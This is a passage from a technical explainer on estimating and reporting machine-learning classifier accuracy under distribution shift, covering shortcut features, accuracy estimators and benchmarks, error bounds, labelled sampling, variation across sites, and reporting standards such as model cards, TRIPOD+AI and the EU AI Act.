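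Another common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to test examples that resemble the deployment inputs. Its usual assumption, described in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. That assumption fails here because, when the shortcuts contradict the core feature, they are right 64% of the time in the test data but only 10% once they become random. Weighting therefore gives the same 85.8% estimate as average confidence. Agreement between networks would not help either if they were copies with the same weights, because they would agree on every input in both datasets.

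### Tests on many kinds of shift

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of such methods, covering 29 OOD datasets, 10 estimators and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracies. This correlation can be high even when the estimates are inaccurate. Many earlier papers compared only models with the same architecture and reported correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues mixed architectures, which is harder and closer to the choice developers face.

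The table shows results for ATC, agreement and COTT. COTT compares a classifier's predictions on new inputs with the label frequencies in the test data. The last column shows how many of the ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7.

| OOD data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (objects in new surroundings) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
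| ImageNet-V2 (a re-creation) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The last three datasets have strong spurious correlations, and Yu and colleagues tested each model on the group where models usually do worst. Nearly every estimator failed on these groups. A method that works on one of them may also give misleading estimates on another. Difference of confidences, which lowers the estimate by the drop in average confidence, had a correlation of 0.83 on Waterbirds and −0.75 on CheXpert. Most estimators did well on NICO++, so new backgrounds alone don't explain the failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ changes the inputs more than the relation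 between inputs and labels.

They attribute the failures to overconfidence. Classifiers trained on CelebA tend to be very confident that a blond man isn't blond. The worked example shows how overconfidence can reverse a ranking. When both shortcuts point to the wrong label, accuracy is 0%, but average confidence is 67.5%. If the classifier weighted each shortcut as if it were right 95% of the time, average confidence would rise to 97.8% while accuracy stayed at 0%. A classifier that relies more on shortcuts can therefore look better on this group.

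Two features of the benchmark weaken the evidence slightly. There were only 30 models for each of the three datasets, so correlations between about −0.36 and 0.36 could be due to chance. Each of the three groups also contains a single label, which violates COTT's assumption that label frequencies change little and may explain its strongly negative results. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments (2026)* found that a related estimator was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels, with most errors below 10 percentage points.

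To check whether having a single label was the problem, Yu and colleagues tested five estimators separately on each category of PACS, a set of pictures in four artistic styles. The estimators' average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category, compared with 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. This supports the paper's conclusion that spurious correlations play a key role, although PACS also differs from the other datasets in its images and number of classes.

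### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its deployment accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the probability of each label given the input. Different shifts can produce the same inputs with different labels.

For example, suppose half the test reviews are positive, and an exclamation mark ends 80% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. A classifier that uses only the mark has 85% test accuracy. In deployment, the share of reviews that end with the mark rises from 45% to 73%. There are at least three possible explanations:

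- More reviews are positive, and people punctuate each kind as before (label shift). Accuracy is 81%.
- A review with given punctuation is as likely to be positive as before (covariate shift). Accuracy is 87%.
- Half the reviews are still positive, but people now use the mark without regard to their verdict. Accuracy is 50%.

The classifier uses only the mark, which is equally common in all three cases. Collecting more inputs would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about sets of predicted labels, and notes that an assumption such as label shift or covariate shift can restore guarantees.

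Sometimes the inputs do show that a shortcut has become unreliable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study proxies, measurements that stand in for an unrecorded cause. In their example, the outcome is the sum of a recorded cause, an unrecorded cause and noise. The proxy equals the unrecorded cause minus the recorded one, plus noise. If the proxy becomes noisier, its variance rises, which can be measured without labels. Zuo and Wang's method learns from several labelled environments when to drop a proxy. It improved predictions in simulations and two applications, though the gains on census income were small.

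They also show that a shift in the unrecorded cause and a shift in its proxy can change the recorded inputs in the same way but favour different predictors. No summary of the inputs is then enough to choose the predictor. Suppose the proxy is a laboratory value and its average rises by 2. Either the patients are sicker or the laboratory's machine now reads too high. The recorded inputs have exactly the same distribution in both cases. Under Zuo and Wang's equations, predictors fitted to unshifted data have the following average squared errors.

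| Explanation | Recorded cause only | Recorded cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are sicker | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Machine reads too high | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The proxy helps in the first case and hurts in the second. An estimator that uses only the inputs must assign the first predictor the same error in both cases, even though the true errors are 6.0 and 2.0.

### A bound based on disagreement

Some methods give a guarantee for a restricted set of changes instead of a single estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier estimators overestimate accuracy most when the true accuracy is low. They therefore search for a plausible worst case by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on data from the training source and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment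 inputs. The critic is a linear classifier that uses the first classifier's internal features or outputs.

The discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement on deployment inputs minus its rate on the source data. With probability at least 1 − δ, deployment error is at most

test error + discrepancy + √((*n* + 4*m*) log(1/δ) / (2*nm*)),

where *n* is the number of labelled source examples and *m* is the number of deployment inputs. Suppose test error is 7% and the critic disagrees on 2% of test inputs and 30% of deployment inputs. With 5,000 of each and δ = 5%, the last term is 3.9 points. Deployment error is then at most 38.9%, so accuracy is at least 61.1%.

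The guarantee assumes that the true labels don't have a larger discrepancy than the critic. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that an older family of bounds has a similar limit, because they contain a term linking training and test labels that generally can't be estimated without test labels. Rosenfeld and Garg report that their bound held in almost every test, even when accuracy dropped by 70 points. The few exceptions involved one type of learned representation.

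However, the image benchmarks they list don't include Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert, and the bound can fail in the two-shortcut example. When both shortcuts reverse, the best critic that uses only the three cues follows the core feature. It disagrees with the classifier on 10% of test inputs and 58% of deployment inputs. Ignoring the sampling term, the bound gives an accuracy of at least 44.8%, but the true accuracy is 32.8%. The bound fails because the critic is also wrong on inputs where all three cues are wrong, and these become more common when the shortcuts reverse. If the core feature were always right, the critic would match the true labels and the bound would hold.

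### A certificate for known edits

Alavi's certificate needs no deployment data. It starts from edits that change one suspected shortcut, such as swapping an image's background, and covers any mixture of original and correctly edited data:

1. Measure the classifier's error on fresh labelled data from the training source.
2. For each type of edit, measure how often it changes the classifier's answer.
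3. Have people check a sample of edits, and calculate an upper limit, *d*, on the share that damaged the core feature. If 50 edits contain no damage, the limit is 5.8% at 95% confidence.

The bound on error is then

source error + margin + (share of changed answers + margin) / (1 − *d*),

using the edit type with the largest final term. The margins allow for sampling error. The proof also assumes that the program that filters the edits accepts them without regard to the image's content. If it tended to reject the edits that change the classifier's answer, the certificate would understate the risk.

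On Waterbirds-2S, the certificate held in all 20 cases but was loose. Its upper bounds on the error ranged from 7.8% to 8.9%, while the observed error was 1.6% to 1.8%. On the cats and dogs, the average bound was 40% and the measured error was 27%. Much of the gap may come from the margins. With 2,000 labelled images and 2,000 edits of each of two types, the margins alone would add at least 6.7 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence.

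The certificate doesn't cover reversed shortcuts, shortcuts without an edit, or several edits at once. In the worked example, randomising one shortcut changes 13% of the answers, so the lower bound on accuracy is 79.8%, ignoring sampling margins. Accuracy is above this bound, at 85.0%, when one shortcut becomes random. It falls below the bound in two cases the certificate doesn't cover, to 77.2% when one shortcut reverses and 70.0% when both become random.

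### What a small labelled sample adds

A developer can estimate deployment accuracy without any assumption about the shift by labelling a random sample of deployment inputs. If the classifier is right on 70 of 100 labelled inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 79%. That interval excludes both the test accuracy of 92.8% and the average confidence of 85.8%.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The next table gives 95% margins in percentage points. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any accuracy and sample size, so its margins are wider.

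| Labelled inputs | Accuracy near 93% | Accuracy near 70% | Any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.1 | ±9.0 | ±13.6 |
| 400 | ±2.5 | ±4.5 | ±6.8 |
| 1,000 | ±1.6 | ±2.8 | ±4.3 |
| 10,000 | ±0.5 | ±0.9 | ±1.4 |

A few hundred labels are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Small labeled samples can also help developers choose between models, as in Teney and colleagues' tissue-slide experiment.

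Unlabelled inputs can make an accuracy estimate more precise without adding labels. In the worked example with both shortcuts random, a developer knows from the unlabelled data that 25%, 50% and 25% of inputs fall at the three confidence levels. If the developer divides 100 labels among the levels in those proportions, the margin of error falls from 9.0 to 5.9 points, which would otherwise require about 230 randomly chosen labels. This works even though the probabilities attached to the confidence levels are wrong, because accuracy differs between the levels.

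Measuring accuracy on rare groups takes many more labels. If a flip group makes up 1% of deployment inputs, a random sample of 400 contains about four examples from it. Measuring accuracy on the group to within 10 points takes up to 96 examples, which means labeling about 9,600 random inputs. A developer who knows the shortcuts can instead search for inputs on which they disagree and label those, but this won't find groups defined by a shortcut nobody has noticed.

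How the developer chooses the sample also matters. If a hospital checks only the patients its classifier flags, it learns how many alerts are correct but not how many ill patients the classifier missed. A sample describes only the period it came from, so the hospital needs new labels if its scanner or patient population later changes.

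## Reporting confidence in a classifier's accuracy

A developer who reports "92.8% accuracy" leaves four questions open: how much the figure depends on which cases were tested, how much it would change if the model were retrained, how much it varies between sites, and how it would change if the shortcuts became less reliable. Answering each requires its own data and calculation.

| Source of uncertainty | What to calculate | Data needed |
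|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Confidence interval for test accuracy | Labelled test cases |
| Training runs | Range for another copy | Several copies trained with different seeds |
| Sites | Prediction interval for a new site | Labelled cases from several sites |
| Shifts in shortcuts | Accuracy under listed scenarios | Accuracy on each flip group |

### Sampling error

If a classifier has accuracy *a* on *n* independent test cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

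*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

For 92.8% on 10,000 cases, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 92.3% to 93.3%.

The formula gives too narrow an interval when cases come in clusters, such as several X-rays of the same patient. If each patient contributes *m* images, and ρ is the correlation between the results (right or wrong) on two images of one patient, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 0.8 points.

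### Variation between training runs

To measure this variation, a developer trains *k* copies with different seeds and calculates the mean and the standard deviation, *s*, of their accuracies. The 95% range for one more copy is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*),

where *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten copies, the range extends 2.4 standard deviations either way.

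The developer should do this for each flip group as well as for test accuracy, because copies with nearly equal test accuracy can differ greatly on a flip group, as the 100 copies of BERT did. But the formula assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. On the swapped sentences in HANS, BERT's mean was 19% and its standard deviation was 17 points, so the formula gives a range from −15% to 53%, although the best copy scored 66%. When the scores don't fit a bell curve, it is better to list them.

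Part of the spread in accuracy between copies is due to chance. If two copies typically differ in whether they are right on a share *d* of the *n* test cases, and these differences are independent between cases, chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(*d*/(2*n*)). With *d* = 4% and 10,000 cases, that is 0.14 percentage points. A developer whose copies vary no more than this has no evidence that one is better than another.

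### Variation between sites

Medical statisticians estimate this variation with a random-effects meta-analysis, which Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, describe for prediction models. The method assumes that each site has its own true performance, and that these true values vary around a mean μ with variance τ². The measured result at each site also contains sampling error. From *k* sites, we can calculate two intervals:

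- for the mean across sites, μ̂ ± *t* × √*q* × σ̂, with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom;
- for a new site, μ̂ ± *t* × √(τ̂² + σ̂²), with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom.

Hats mark estimates. σ̂ is the standard error of the mean, and *q* is a correction, usually close to 1, based on how widely the sites scatter. Adding sites reduces σ̂ and so narrows the confidence interval for the mean, but it doesn't reduce τ, which measures real differences between sites. The prediction interval therefore stays wide however many sites the developer tests.

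Suppose a classifier's typical accuracy is 88%, τ is 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and each site supplies 1,000 labelled cases.

| Sites tested | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% to 96% | 0.5% to 99.99% |
| 5 | 80% to 93% | 56% to 98% |
| 10 | 84% to 91% | 69% to 96% |
| 100 | 87% to 89% | 73% to 95% |

These calculations use the log-odds, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and then convert back to percentages. Snell and colleagues recommend this scale for the AUC because the AUC's distribution across sites is often skewed. Their example is QRISK2, a model that predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested in 25 general practices. The prediction interval for its AUC in a new practice was 0.67 to 0.92 when calculated on the log-odds scale and 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale. The average AUC was nearly the same on both scales.

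The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model had AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems. If we ignore sampling error within each system, the confidence interval for the mean AUC is 0.79 to 0.93, but the prediction interval for a fifth system is 0.48 to 0.98. The prediction interval includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, so four systems are too few to rule out that the model would do no better than chance at a fifth.

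The accuracy of predicted probabilities can vary even more than the AUC. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model of hospital deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The prediction interval for the AUC was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, it was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice the predicted number.

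A developer with training data from several hospitals can estimate how much accuracy varies between hospitals before release by training on all but one hospital, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* did this for emergency abdominal surgery, using the seven of 11 centres that contributed at least 50 patients.

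A prediction interval applies only to new sites that resemble the tested ones. Snell and colleagues also warn that the interval becomes less reliable when the effects of the predictors vary substantially between sites. A shortcut that reverses is an extreme case of such variation. If the shortcut worked at every tested site, the interval can't include the accuracy at a site where the shortcut reverses, except by chance.

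### Shifts in shortcuts

For these shifts, a developer can calculate accuracy under stated scenarios. In the earlier worked example with two shortcuts, accuracy is 100% when both are right, 90% when one is wrong and 0% when both are. If the shortcuts are right on shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of deployment inputs, and still fail independently, deployment accuracy is

*r*₁*r*₂ × 100% + (*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 2*r*₁*r*₂) × 90% + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) × 0%.

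If each shortcut can be right anywhere from 20% of the time (fully reversed) to 80% (as in the test data), accuracy can range from 32.8% to 92.8%. If the shortcuts' failures can also overlap in any way, accuracy can range from 20% to 96%.

The sampling interval of 92.3% to 93.3% is correct, but it applies only to accuracy on new data from the same source as the test set. Testing on ten times as many cases would narrow it to about 0.2 points either way, but would not change the range of 33% to 93% across scenarios. The test data don't show how likely each scenario is, so that range is not a 95% interval.

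### A model report for the two-shortcut classifier

Suppose this classifier sorts film reviews. One shortcut is a closing exclamation mark, which suggests praise, and the other is the word "sequel", which suggests criticism. With 10,000 test reviews, the results by flip group would be as follows.

| Shortcuts that are wrong | Reviews | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,400 | 100% | 99.9% to 100% |
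| Exclamation mark only | 1,600 | 90% | 88.5% to 91.5% |
| "Sequel" only | 1,600 | 90% | 88.5% to 91.5% |
| Both | 400 | 0% | 0% to 0.9% |

The developer could then publish this report. The source of the reviews and the retraining results are invented for illustration.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test result | 92.8% of 10,000 reviews correct (95% interval 92.3% to 93.3%) |
| Scope | This trained copy, on English reviews from one website, January to June 2026, one review per writer |
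| Flip groups | 100% with neither shortcut wrong, 90% with either one wrong, 0% with both wrong |
| Retraining | Ten other copies: test accuracy 92.6% to 93.2%; accuracy with both shortcuts wrong 0% to 9% |
| Other websites | Not tested, so no prediction interval |
| Scenarios | One shortcut random: 85.0%. Both random: 70.0%. One reversed: 77.2%. Both reversed: 32.8% |
| Conditions | Accuracy is at least 80% if each shortcut is right on at least 61% of reviews, the shortcuts fail independently, and the core feature stays 90% reliable |
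| What voids the claim | Use on another website, retraining, a new definition of "positive", or low-confidence answers on more than 12% of reviews |

With the 12% limit, the developer can monitor the classifier without labels. Low-confidence answers are those in which the shortcuts together outweigh the core feature. Their share rises from 10% in the test data to 13% if one shortcut becomes random and to 58% if both reverse. With a sample of 10,000 new reviews, the developer can measure this share to within about 0.6 points, which is precise enough to detect either change.

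The alarm would miss a change in the website's definition of a positive review, so the developer also needs to label a random sample from time to time.

### Why one-cue-at-a-time tables are not enough

A developer might instead test each shortcut separately. Averaged over all reviews, the classifier is right 98% of the time when the exclamation mark points to the correct label and 72% of the time when it points to the wrong one. The figures for "sequel" are the same. The developer could not tell from these figures that accuracy is 0% when both shortcuts are wrong.

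Reporting accuracy only on reviews where a single shortcut is wrong understates the effect of two wrong shortcuts. Accuracy is 100% when neither shortcut is wrong, 90% when one is, and 0% when both are. The last figure would be 80% if the two 10-point drops simply added up. The separate gaps on UrbanCars understate the combined effect in the same way.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a legal case with the same structure. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But those women were all White, and those Black workers were all men.

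A complete table of accuracy by group is impractical with many shortcuts, since eight shortcuts define 256 groups, most with few or no test cases. A developer can still report accuracy when each shortcut is wrong, when the strongest pairs are wrong, and when all are wrong. Editing inputs can supply test cases for the rare groups. Reporting how far each shortcut moves the margin also helps. In Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts, these movements predicted accuracy on the combinations very well.

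### What reporting standards require

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. It lists intended and out-of-scope uses and gives results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. The groups can be kinds of people, instruments or environments. Developers can report results for flip groups in the same format, but Mitchell and colleagues don't tell them to look for shortcuts.

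*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and identify differences between the development and evaluation data. They should also describe whether and how they measured variation between hospitals or countries, but need to report the results only "if examined". The checklist is a minimum standard for reporting, so a study can follow it completely and still have tested a model at only one hospital.

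Studies often fail to meet even this limited requirement. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found that adherence to the checklist averaged 79%, but was only 23% for handling variation in performance. The review covers one narrow field, so adherence may be higher in others.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and metrics, but the article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require confidence intervals or results by group. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, which could include a shortcut the provider has found.

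| Uncertainty | Model cards | TRIPOD+AI | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals | Not specified |
| Training runs | Averaging over runs given as an example | No specific item | Not specified |
| Sites | Results by instrument and environment | Results if examined | Not specified |
| Shifts in shortcuts | Out-of-scope uses and caveats | Limitations and generalisability | Consistent performance, with no method specified |

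These duties do not apply yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that both dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under these duties only if their design later changes significantly.

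The standards could settle much of what Article 15 leaves open. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they will describe how providers can comply and that following them will create a presumption of conformity. If reporting a single test accuracy satisfies the standards, providers will have little legal reason to report more.

Recent proposals start from the claim that a test result should support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that distinguishes five kinds of validity. Three are especially relevant to shortcuts:

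- construct validity, whether the test measures the intended ability, such as recognising a recommendation rather than punctuation;
- content validity, whether the test covers all the relevant aspects of that ability;
- external validity, whether the result holds in other settings.

The other two kinds of validity are criterion validity, which is agreement with an established standard, and consequential validity, which is attention to the consequences of using the test. A random test set from the training source can give a precise result without establishing construct or external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly says that evidence that AI assistance caused an effect in one trial doesn't show that it would have the same effect in other populations or with other versions of the system.

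In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common record that links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and metric behind it. They applied it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the model, benchmark and metric combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, each pair had results from only one party. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that their software didn't process, but a reader of the public record would still lack them.

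### Objections to reporting ranges

Even a range as wide as 33% to 93% can help a developer choose between classifiers. For example, the two-shortcut classifier is more accurate than one that uses only the core feature as long as both shortcuts are equally reliable and right more than 75% of the time. A buyer who needs 80% accuracy can check whether each shortcut is right on at least 61% of their own reviews. If they can't, the wide range is a reason to label a sample before relying on the classifier. Four hundred labels would measure its accuracy to within 5 points.

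Another valid objection is that the worst case depends on which shifts the developer lists. The lowest accuracy is 70.0% if the list includes only shortcuts becoming random, 32.8% if it includes reversal, and 20% if it also includes changes in overlap. A range therefore can't be interpreted without its list. The list also can't include shortcuts that nobody has found. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, neutralising the four known ones left worst-group accuracy at 0%.

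Developers can use recorded information about the data to test whether a classifier relies on some cues they haven't identified. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.78 on its test X-rays. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, recent falls and other characteristics, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched hospital variables, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to chance. The researchers didn't need to know which marks in the image revealed the scanner. But matching can also remove legitimate evidence, since a recent fall does make a fracture more likely.

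Developers can also choose a favourable list, or report only their best site. In the earlier example, where typical accuracy was 88%, the best of ten sites would typically reach about 94%. Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals may encourage such selection by requiring a test at one outside site. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and suggest third-party audits.

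Registration makes selective reporting easier to detect. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should say where readers can find the study protocol and registration, or state that none exists. If the protocol names the sites, shortcuts and scenarios before testing begins, readers can see which results are missing. A developer can still choose easy scenarios at the start, so an auditor or buyer should be able to add their own.
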